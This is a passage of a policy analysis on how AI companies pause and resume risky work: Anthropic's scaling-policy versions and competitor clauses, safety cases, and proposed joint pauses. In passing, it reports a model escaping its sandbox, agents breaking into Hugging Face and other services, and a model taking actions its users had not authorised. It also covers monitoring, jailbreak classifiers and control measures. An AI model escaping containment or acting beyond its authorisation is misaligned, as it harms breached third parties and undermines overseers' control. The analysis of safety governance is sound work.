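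In its account of 18 November 2026, OpenAI relies on "defense in depth", meaning several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can still help. The argument is sound for layers as different as a network barrier and a person reading alerts, but weaker if several layers are AI models with similar training, since they may miss the same things.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 is a clear early example of a company passing a gate by adding safeguards before it had confirmed the danger. Its Responsible Scaling Policy then required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for its earlier models but could not for Opus 4, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards. It ruled out a need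 for the next level, ASL-4, and released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 safeguards.

ASL-3 had separate standards for deployment and security. For deployment, Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden questions rather than just one. Its main defence was classifiers that checked conversations in real time for dangerous weapons-related material. It also looked for jailbreaks afterwards, paid outsiders to report them, and planned to retrain the classifiers on what it found.

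Anthropic had published tests of a prototype earlier that year. Of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, 86 per cent succeeded against the model without classifiers and 4.4 per cent succeeded with them. The classifiers raised the refusal of harmless requests by less than half a percentage point but required about 24 per cent more computing. In a public challenge that February, four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Because some attacks still succeeded, Anthropic had good reason to pair the classifiers with ways of finding and fixing failures.

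Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One required two people to authorise access to them. Another limited how fast data could leave the computers that hold them, which works because the weights are so large. If a model's weights took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them, and the security team would have that long to notice. The standard was meant to protect against attackers such as criminal groups. It didn't cover attacks by the most capable states or, after Anthropic reworded it earlier that month, by sophisticated insiders.

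The decision was easy to reverse. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if more testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. A mistaken activation would therefore have used some extra computing power and wrongly blocked some questions for a few months. Precaution was also easier because Anthropic had prepared the safeguards in advance and could release the model the same day. A company without ready safeguards would have had to choose between following its rule and keeping its launch date.

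### Reopening in part

A company can meet its restart condition for some users before others. A model that is too dangerous to release to 50 million unvetted users may be acceptably safe with 50 vetted organisations, so the developer can give those organisations access while it works on safeguards for wider release.

In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws, off general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to large technology companies and other partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations were to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic planned to try new cybersecurity safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering models of this class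 widely.

Anthropic's system card for the model stated that the Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the company to hold back general release. Anthropic held it back because of a separate judgement about cyber risk. The decision was cautious, but Anthropic could have reversed it without breaking its policy, and the policy contained no restart condition that an outsider could use to check when wider release was justified.

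OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026. They belonged to Daybreak Red, OpenAI's access tier for authorised security work such as penetration testing, in which specialists break into a system with its owner's permission. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

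Those results explain both the rating and the case for releasing the model. OpenAI sent 304 critical Linux findings, with proposed fixes, to the software's maintainers. Fixing flaws is itself a risk treatment because it reduces the harm any attacker can do, including one using a different model. But it works only after maintainers accept the fixes and users install them, and an AI model can find flaws faster than volunteers can repair them.

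Restricting access mainly lowers the risk of misuse. Each additional customer is another organisation whose passwords a criminal might steal or whose employee might turn dishonest. If each customer had a 0.5 per cent chance per year of letting the model fall into the wrong hands, the chance of at least one such failure would be 22 per cent with 50 customers and 92 per cent with 500. A company therefore needs a condition for each time it widens access, as well as for when it first grants it. According to CNA, OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all approved Daybreak Red customers "over the coming weeks". This is a schedule, not a condition such as the first group having used the model for a month without a serious incident.

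Research can also resume in part. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI examined its paused research jobs one at a time. Some resumed under new controls, and others stayed paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. This order partly solves the problem that broad halts also stop the research needed to end them. Before going ahead with its largest planned RL run, OpenAI sought evidence from smaller training runs. It is safer to discover bad behaviour in small runs, but a larger run may produce abilities or behaviours that the small ones did not.

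### Safety cases

A company that has tested its safeguards separately still has to show that together they make the activity safe. Engineers in dangerous industries do this with a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Google DeepMind requires at its critical levels. They start with a main claim, divide it into smaller claims and support each with evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as applying to a given context, so a case for one use of a system does not automatically cover another.

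For an RL run, the main claim might be that the run will not harm anyone outside the company. An engineer could divide it as follows:

- The model can't reach the internet, as shown by repeated attempts to break out of its sandbox.
- If it does get out, the monitors will notice in time, as shown by replays and live alerts.
- Staff can then stop the job at once, for example with OpenAI's Control Room.
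- The model rarely tries to get out, as shown by alignment tests.

After a stop, this structure helps the company see which part of its argument has failed. The September escape disproved a claim like the first in the list, although the speed of the alert supported one like the second. Before restarting, the company would have to produce new evidence that its barriers hold and ask whether the other claims are strong enough to rely on if the barriers fail again.

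OpenAI published guidelines for such documents on 28 September 2026, eight days after that escape. They cover technical safeguards, how a company should run its training, and the investigation of incidents.

The technical guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* begin with training. Developers should use AI agents and human reviewers to clean up the training tasks, so that a model doesn't earn rewards for cheating. They should measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress. Graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model punished for what it writes there may learn to hide its intentions. Developers should also use partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox and every service the final model could touch. They should keep records of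 what agents do in storage that nobody can alter.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from a Chinese technology site, describes OpenAI's proposal that several senior managers review the safety case for a training run, each with the power to block it. These would include the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. OpenAI also wants to be able to trace where a misaligned model's output has gone, such as into another model's training data, so that staff can undo its effects. Restarting the original run safely would do little good if the model's successor had already learned from the bad data.

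The guidelines cover RL training only, and not the use of models inside or outside the company. The safety reviews between stages, which the November account describes, fill part of that gap. OpenAI expects different evidence at each stage because the protections change:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in sandboxed environments | Isolation from the live internet, and monitoring |
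| Internal deployment | OpenAI's staff, for practical work | Alignment, controls in the surrounding system, and monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside the company | Alignment and controls in the surrounding system, with monitoring in most settings |

The first move, from research to internal use, may be the riskier one for a model that can act on its own. In research, a barrier limits what a misbehaving model can do. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* notes that once staff use the model for practical work, it can reach more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal systems. A review before this move has to show that the model will behave well with real access, using evidence gathered mostly before it had that access. Anthropic faced the same problem with Mythos Preview and, for the first time, held an early version back for a 24-hour alignment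 review before widespread internal use. A day is enough to find frequent misbehaviour but not a failure that appears once in a million sessions.

OpenAI already measures how reliably its monitors detect unsafe behaviour, and Altman and Brockman proposed extending this to the industry in an essay published at the end of November. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they proposed that the criteria for passing the first of a series of capability thresholds focus on whether people can still monitor the models. They would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to compute, but a developer would still have to show how good monitoring must be before work could continue.

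### How far the comparison with aviation goes

OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It attributes the difficulty to the "emergent complexity" that comes with each new level of ability. An aircraft engineer can use failure rates from millions of hours of flight with similar parts, but evidence from one AI model may not carry over to a more capable one, whose behaviour nobody has yet observed.

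David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's public safety reports until he left in 2026, thinks the companies are also less careful than they could be. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes him as saying that OpenAI and its rivals work "with far less redundancy and rigor" than older dangerous industries. He wants the "careful, time-consuming planning" of nuclear plants and busy airports, as quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. OpenAI's explanation does not resolve this complaint, because if AI systems are harder to understand than reactors, a developer has a reason to want more backup systems and more time between launches.

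Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that more care would be enough. He writes that safety engineers usually begin by drawing a boundary around the system, specifying the conditions in which it will operate, and concentrating on harm from its intended use. In his view, applying these methods to a very capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific questions about how intelligent systems work. An aircraft has a specified range of speeds and heights, but people use a general model for tasks its developer never listed. Frontier frameworks also address deliberate misuse, which the usual method sets aside.

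This is a good reason to distrust a safety case for a model with broad access to the world. It is a weaker objection to a safety case for a single RL run, where the developer chooses the tasks, tools and network connections and can draw a fairly clear boundary. A case for that run could reasonably rest on containment, without a theory of the model's goals.

### The developer as author of its own case

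Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She thought engineers learn more by trying to show how a system could be unsafe.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 supports this objection. The patrol aircraft, which had a recent safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had missed the dangers that destroyed it. An AI company has a shorter record to make it complacent, but its launch date and competitors can also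 bias its staff toward assuming a system is safe.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, and to call them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would think about danger. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to AI. It proposes that whoever makes the decision should read both a safety case and a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous, and weigh the two as a court would.

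OpenAI's guidelines contain milder remedies, including dissents in the form of a pre-mortem, in which staff imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. This makes it easier to raise doubts without seeming disloyal. The vetoes also let doubters block a decision. Outside assessors can look for what insiders missed, and their work is meant to complement the safety cases, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

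The same blogger welcomed the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* but thought that even full compliance would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He distrusts listing the remaining risks one by one, since a list can leave out the risk that matters. He would also count a model's attempt to break its limits as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. That change would do a lot to counter confirmation bias. If a model tries to escape 50 times and succeeds once, a company that records only the success will see one failed barrier, which it can repair. Recording every attempt would also show the company that the model keeps trying and that repairing the barrier has not fixed the cause.

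If the research team writes the case for resuming work, the head of safety sees only the tests that team chose to run. To use her veto well, she needs her own staff to run different tests, and enough time before the restart for them to finish.

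## Exceptions for competitors and changes to the rule

A stop rule may not bind a developer even when the danger remains, either because the rule has an exception for competitors' actions or because the developer has rewritten it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented example of both. In 2023, the company promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Since February 2026, it has promised this only in certain competitive situations, and by July it had published nine versions of the policy.

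### The pause promised in 2023

Anthropic's original policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Even this promise had an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In such an emergency, Anthropic could substantially loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

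Version 2.0 followed in October 2024. In the changelog of version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic describes version 2.0 as keeping "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". If a model crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. Otherwise, it would withdraw the model, and it would pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security met the required standard.

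Version 2.0 also had a competitor clause in a footnote. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, including the duty to pause, because its models would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

### Version 3.0 and its three situations

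Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, reversed that default. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what others do from those it recommends to the whole industry. The company writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

Anthropic's own commitments can fall far short of what it recommends for developers in general. For models that could help create novel biological or chemical weapons, it recommends that developers show that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to misuse or steal the model. This would probably require security at about level 4 on the RAND scale. Anthropic itself plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which it designed with weaker attackers in mind, and will apply them to more kinds of use.

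Its remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors:

| Situation | Condition | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do so | Delay development and deployment as needed to reach a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
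| Competitors are careful | It has "strong evidence" that all competitors who have, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on its own and that it could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

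Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has the same three situations. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so. This adds no duty, since a company can always choose to pause its own work.

Neither promise to delay applies without a highly capable model. In version 3.0, the working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is a plausible cause, and further acceleration looks likely. In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently,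 for a combined 9-fold gain. At double speed, a year would bring a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain.

Anthropic also clarified that this second test measures the overall pace of progress. If progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI tools, but the tools bring it back to normal, the threshold has not been crossed, even though the tools have doubled the rate. That makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway progress, but it also means that AI could be doing much of the research at Anthropic before the promises apply. A model that could help design a new pathogen would not trigger the promises unless it also met one of the tests for AI research.

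The evidence requirements also make a delay less likely. Both promises are rule-in triggers, meaning that Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. If it can't tell how close its rivals are or how good their safeguards are, it has no duty to stop. But a delay made while Anthropic is ahead can end as soon as it no longer believes it has a significant lead, and delaying uses up that lead. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, leading US developers are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were two months ahead and its safeguards needed six months of work, the promise could lapse with four months of work left.

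The promise about careful competitors is fragile for a different reason, because it requires all of them to be careful. Suppose Anthropic has five close competitors and, for each, an independent 90 per cent chance of finding strong evidence of good safeguards. The chance that it finds such evidence for all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

Anthropic added one substantial check. It publishes a Risk Report, an assessment of its models' overall risk, every three to six months. If the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible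 Scaling Officer only had to inform the Trust of their decisions. Trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic can now block this one kind of decision, though it is unclear who determines whether the argument about rivals played a major role.

### Competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework covers the case in which another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if:

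- it assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition sets a low minimum. If a rival's filter blocked half of all attempts to get help with a weapon and OpenAI's blocked 99.9 per cent, OpenAI could weaken its filter to block only 51 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. Of 100,000 attempts, 49,000 would then succeed instead of 100. The condition on overall risk therefore matters more, and whether OpenAI met it would depend on how many of the people making those attempts would otherwise have used the rival's model.

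OpenAI's clause still differs from Anthropic's in what happens when a company doesn't know enough about its rivals:

| What the company knows | OpenAI, 2025 framework | Anthropic, version 3.4, for a highly capable model |
|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | Normal requirements apply | Must delay until it can argue that the risk is contained |
| All close rivals are careful | Normal requirements apply | Must delay until it matches them |
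| A close rival is careless | May lower its safeguards, under the conditions above | No duty to delay |
| It cannot tell | Normal requirements apply | No duty to delay |

Companies will probably often be uncertain about their rivals, because they all keep their training plans and security secret. OpenAI has to prove that a rival is careless before it can relax its own requirements, although those requirements are vague in other ways. Anthropic is obliged to delay only if it has found out enough about its rivals.

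Google DeepMind attached fewer conditions. In its February 2025 framework, it presented some measures as recommendations to the industry because they do little good unless everyone adopts them, and it warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Under version 3.1, security that only matches that of similar models elsewhere can be acceptable, so the company's security standard also depends on what rivals do.

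Meta's 2025 framework had no separate exception for competitors, but its "uniquely enable" trigger, which Meta has since widened, had a similar effect. The trigger might never have applied to a dangerous model that only matched a rival's, in which case Meta would not have had to announce that it was relaxing its rules.

### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic justified version 3.0 by arguing that a lone pause could make the world less safe. Its argument has four premises:

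1. When the careful developer stops, its rivals continue.
2. The rivals have weaker safeguards.
3. The careful developer loses influence, including its ability to do safety research.
4. As a result, the risk from rivals grows by more than the risk that the stop removes.

Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The premise that rivals continue is plausible, since each has its own investors and customers. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that companies copy each other's good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice. A pause demands far more than most practices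 that companies copy, so the effect may be too weak to make rivals pause. But if companies follow each other's example as readily as he claims, an analysis of a lone pause should allow for some chance that others slow down too.

There is often a rival with weaker safeguards, but a developer is poorly placed to judge this because it knows its own safeguards in detail and sees other companies' mostly from outside. If two developers each think the other is less careful, at least one of them is mistaken, yet both will conclude that they should continue.

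Losing influence is a serious drawback. A company that falls behind may lose researchers, revenue and the attention of governments, and it can't test safeguards on models it doesn't have. But a company that pauses training of a new model can still do research on its existing ones. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also concedes in a footnote to his November essay that a company can still influence others for the better when it isn't in the lead, though less strongly.

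### How much worse a rival would have to become

The last premise is a claim about quantities, so it is worth putting in numbers. Suppose one developer has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period and its rival has a 3 per cent chance, independently. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = 4.94 per cent.

If the first developer stops and the rival's risk stays the same, the total risk falls to 3 per cent. Stopping increases the total risk only if it pushes the rival's risk above 4.94 per cent, a rise of nearly two-thirds.

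More generally, let *a* be the careful developer's risk and *b* the rival's. Stopping increases total risk only if it raises the rival's risk by more than *a*(1 − *b*), which is close to *a* when *b* is small. For example, a stop that removes two percentage points of risk does harm only if it adds more than about two points to the rival's risk.

| Careful developer's risk | Rival's risk | Total if both continue | Rise in the rival's risk that would cancel the benefit |
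|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 10.45% | 4.5% of its original level |
| 2% | 3% | 4.94% | 65% |
| 8% | 3% | 10.76% | 259% |

The argument against stopping is most convincing when the careful developer adds almost no risk, because even a small loss of influence could outweigh the benefit of stopping. But a stop rule is meant to apply when a company's own model is dangerous, as in the bottom row, where the rival's risk would have to more than triple for the argument to hold.

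The argument is stronger when there are many rivals. If five rivals each carry a 3 per cent risk and a careful developer carries 2 per cent, the total risk is 15.8 per cent. If the careful developer stopped, the total would rise only if each rival's risk went above about 3.4 per cent. That increase is much more plausible than the rise from 3 to 4.94 per cent needed with a single rival, although one company's pause would have to affect all five rivals.

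The calculation also assumes that the two risks are independent, which is more plausible for some dangers than others. A terrorist whom one company's model refuses may use a rival's. In the extreme case, where everyone who could cause a catastrophe with the first model could also do so with the second, the total risk is 3 per cent whether or not the first developer stops. Its pause does not reduce the risk, and any loss of influence makes matters worse. Loss of control is different, because a developer that keeps its AI system switched off prevents that system from escaping, whatever rivals do. A competitor clause is therefore easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control. Anthropic's conditions do not distinguish between the two, and the capability they depend on, automated AI research, mainly raises concerns about control.

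A developer can also pause and resume later, rather than continuing unchanged or stopping for good. Suppose it pauses for a few months and reduces its risk from 2 to 0.5 per cent before resuming. If the rival's risk stays at 3 per cent, the total falls from 5 to 3.5 per cent. The pause would increase total risk only if it pushed the rival's risk above about 4.5 per cent, which seems unlikely for a short pause. The argument against stopping unilaterally is therefore stronger against a permanent halt than against a pause with a restart condition the developer can meet.

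These probabilities are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones well. The calculation shows only that someone who opposes a lone pause can't just say that rivals will continue. They also need some reason to think the pause would make those rivals considerably more dangerous.

### The dispute over version 3.0

In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change. It had hoped that thresholds would mark clear moments at which governments and rivals would agree to act, but the results were too ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models tend to be available by the time such a trial ends.

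Governments had also acted slowly, and Anthropic doubted that it could meet the old policy's higher safety levels alone. It cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states, level 5 on RAND's scale, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose and preferred to state openly what it could and couldn't promise.

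Anthropic also said the old policy had succeeded in some ways. The need to comply had pushed its staff to build better classifiers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic wants to keep this pressure through a published Roadmap of safety goals, which it will grade in public but does not treat as hard commitments. In April 2026, it reported that it had met two of these goals. One was to launch research projects on very strong security, which is much easier than achieving that security. Anthropic has since replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

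The successes can also support keeping safeguards as a condition of launch, because staff built them when the policy required them before a model could launch. If that pressure helped, removing it for the most dangerous models would take away a useful incentive, which public goals may not replace.

People who relied on the old promise also have a fair complaint. In version 3.0, Anthropic writes that the earlier policy "committed" it to reducing risk to acceptable levels "without regard to" whether others did the same. The old rule was less firm than that, because a footnote made an exception for careless rivals. But few readers would have expected that exception to become the general position. Someone who joined the company or defended it to lawmakers because of the promised pause could reasonably feel misled, even if Anthropic made the promise sincerely.

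### Rewriting a rule when it becomes inconvenient

Anthropic's changelogs make it possible to follow the changes that bear on stopping:

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises a pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the promise, doubles the maximum interval between full assessments to six months and drops a numerical safety margin |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance |
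| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Makes promised delays depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Confirms that Anthropic may still choose to pause and redefines the threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Trust demand outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel weapons |
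| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold again and gives fewer staff the complete Risk Reports |

Some of these changes came after a requirement proved hard to meet. Before version 2.0, Anthropic found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It also found that some tests were not designed to show that a model would still be safe if its effective training resources grew sixfold, as was required. Version 2.0 dropped the sixfold figure. Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released its first model under that standard.

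Each change had a defensible reason. More frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests, nobody could reliably predict a sixfold margin, and the main danger under ASL-3 was large numbers of people getting round a model's refusals, not employees stealing the model. Anthropic also disclosed the lapses itself. But a company under pressure to launch a model will find good reasons to loosen a rule more easily than to tighten it, so good reasons are only partly reassuring.

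A company that can rewrite its own rule still has some reason to follow it, because a rewrite needs the board's approval and can lead to resignations, bad press and loss of trust. Suppose these consequences are as bad for the company as losing $200 million. It will then follow the rule when a safeguard costs $50 million, but not when a delay costs $600 million. Anthropic's history fits this pattern, since it met the ASL-3 requirements at what it called reasonable cost and withdrew the harder requirements before any model had reached them. This is a weakness in a stop rule because the most important stops are likely to be the most expensive.

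A company can make its rule harder to change by publishing changes 90 days before they take effect, exempting models already in training from any loosening, or requiring the consent of people who don't profit from a launch. Anthropic requires less. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. The Trust can block a decision that relies heavily on rivals' risks, but the board can remove that power without the Trust's consent.

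In Anthropic's defence, a strict rule that nobody would follow may be worse than a weak one. Governments might delay legislation because they expect the company to stop, then discover when the danger is greatest that it won't. This is a good reason for a company to promise only what it will do, but it doesn't justify every feature of version 3.0. Anthropic could have kept the duty to pause as its default and excused itself when it had confirmed that a careless rival was close behind, much as its own version 2.0 and OpenAI's framework did. That rule would also spare it a futile pause, but the duty would still apply when it knew too little about its competitors.

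A company may also hold back when no rule requires it. Anthropic did this in November 2026 by delaying its next model. In his essay that month, Amodei wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He may well mean it, but he does not say what finding would change his mind, so nobody else could tell when that condition had been met.

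### Stopping together

The case against pausing alone is much weaker if rivals pause too. In the earlier example, if both developers paused until each had reduced its risk to 0.5 per cent, the total risk would fall from 4.94 per cent to about 1 per cent, and neither would fall behind the other.

In September, Amodei (2026) called for a version of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. One reason was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors. Another was the break-in at Hugging Face. He thought that within six to 12 months, more capable agents behaving the same way could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He believed an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

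He proposed three steps:

- Each company would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian states, including China.

The Indian Express reports that he wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time, though he acknowledged that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

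Evaluators inside each company would also make competitor clauses more useful. Anthropic's duty to delay often depends on strong evidence about its rivals' safeguards, which outsiders can rarely get. If evaluators confirmed that every close rival had good safeguards, Anthropic would have to match them, but if they found a careless rival, OpenAI would have the confirmation it needs to relax its own requirements.

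In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. A slowdown that keeps the companies in their current order would benefit the leader. That is a good reason to have someone other than the leading companies set the pace, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

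OpenAI made its own proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. Altman and Brockman write that they increasingly make important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. They want developers to demonstrate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold, and they want limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. They also say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and they want every frontier developer to make the same commitment.

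According to the news site Anews, the proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on the improvements in monitoring needed before each threshold. He also proposed perplexity, which is lower for better models, as a shared measure of progress. To measure it, testers give a model a text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, the geometric mean is the cube root of that, 1/4, and the perplexity is 4.

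A shared threshold requires scores that are comparable across companies. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi welcomes the measure but warns that scores depend on how each company divides text into tokens. Suppose another model also gives the whole text a probability of 1/64 but divides it into six tokens. Its perplexity is 2, although it predicts the text no better than the first. Scoring by character instead of by token would fix this, but developers would still have to agree on the test text and keep it out of their training data.

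A more serious objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining. By thezvi's reading of OpenAI's published scores, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two came from training after pretraining and from new reasoning methods. A threshold based on perplexity alone would have missed that progress. OpenAI wants to use other evaluations alongside perplexity, but those would bring back the difficulties of testing for capabilities directly.

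OpenAI published its scores even though they help competitors, which gives other developers something concrete to respond to. But its November post doesn't give the perplexity at which the first threshold would apply, or the standard of monitoring a developer would have to meet to pass it. Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, according to Mathur. Even if the leading American companies agreed on a perplexity and a monitoring standard, a joint pause longer than that would meet the same objection as a pause by one company, unless Chinese developers also took part.

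## The stops of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each stopped or delayed work on AI models over safety concerns in 2026, without a joint agreement of the kind Amodei and Altman proposed. The narrowest stop covered staff access to a single model, and the broadest covered nearly all of OpenAI's most advanced training. Most followed an accident or a manager's judgement, and only a few involved a threshold in a framework.

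### The long-running model

On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused its staff's access to its long-running model after the model took actions that its users had not authorised. Two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry.

OpenAI gave no dates for the pause and announced it only after staff had had access again for several weeks. It reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards since the restart. It had deliberately made the first version of those safeguards conservative and was adjusting them to cause fewer needless interruptions.

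OpenAI caught this problem because it had let only a few people use the model and had watched what happened. None of the levels in its Preparedness Framework would have caught it, because they describe what a model can do, not whether it respects its user's limits.

### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face break-in

During a test of their abilities in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately halted inference in its research clusters for any job in which a frontier model could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. By 29 July, OpenAI had brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the agents had done (OpenAI, 2026). METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, were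 assessing the agents' behaviour.

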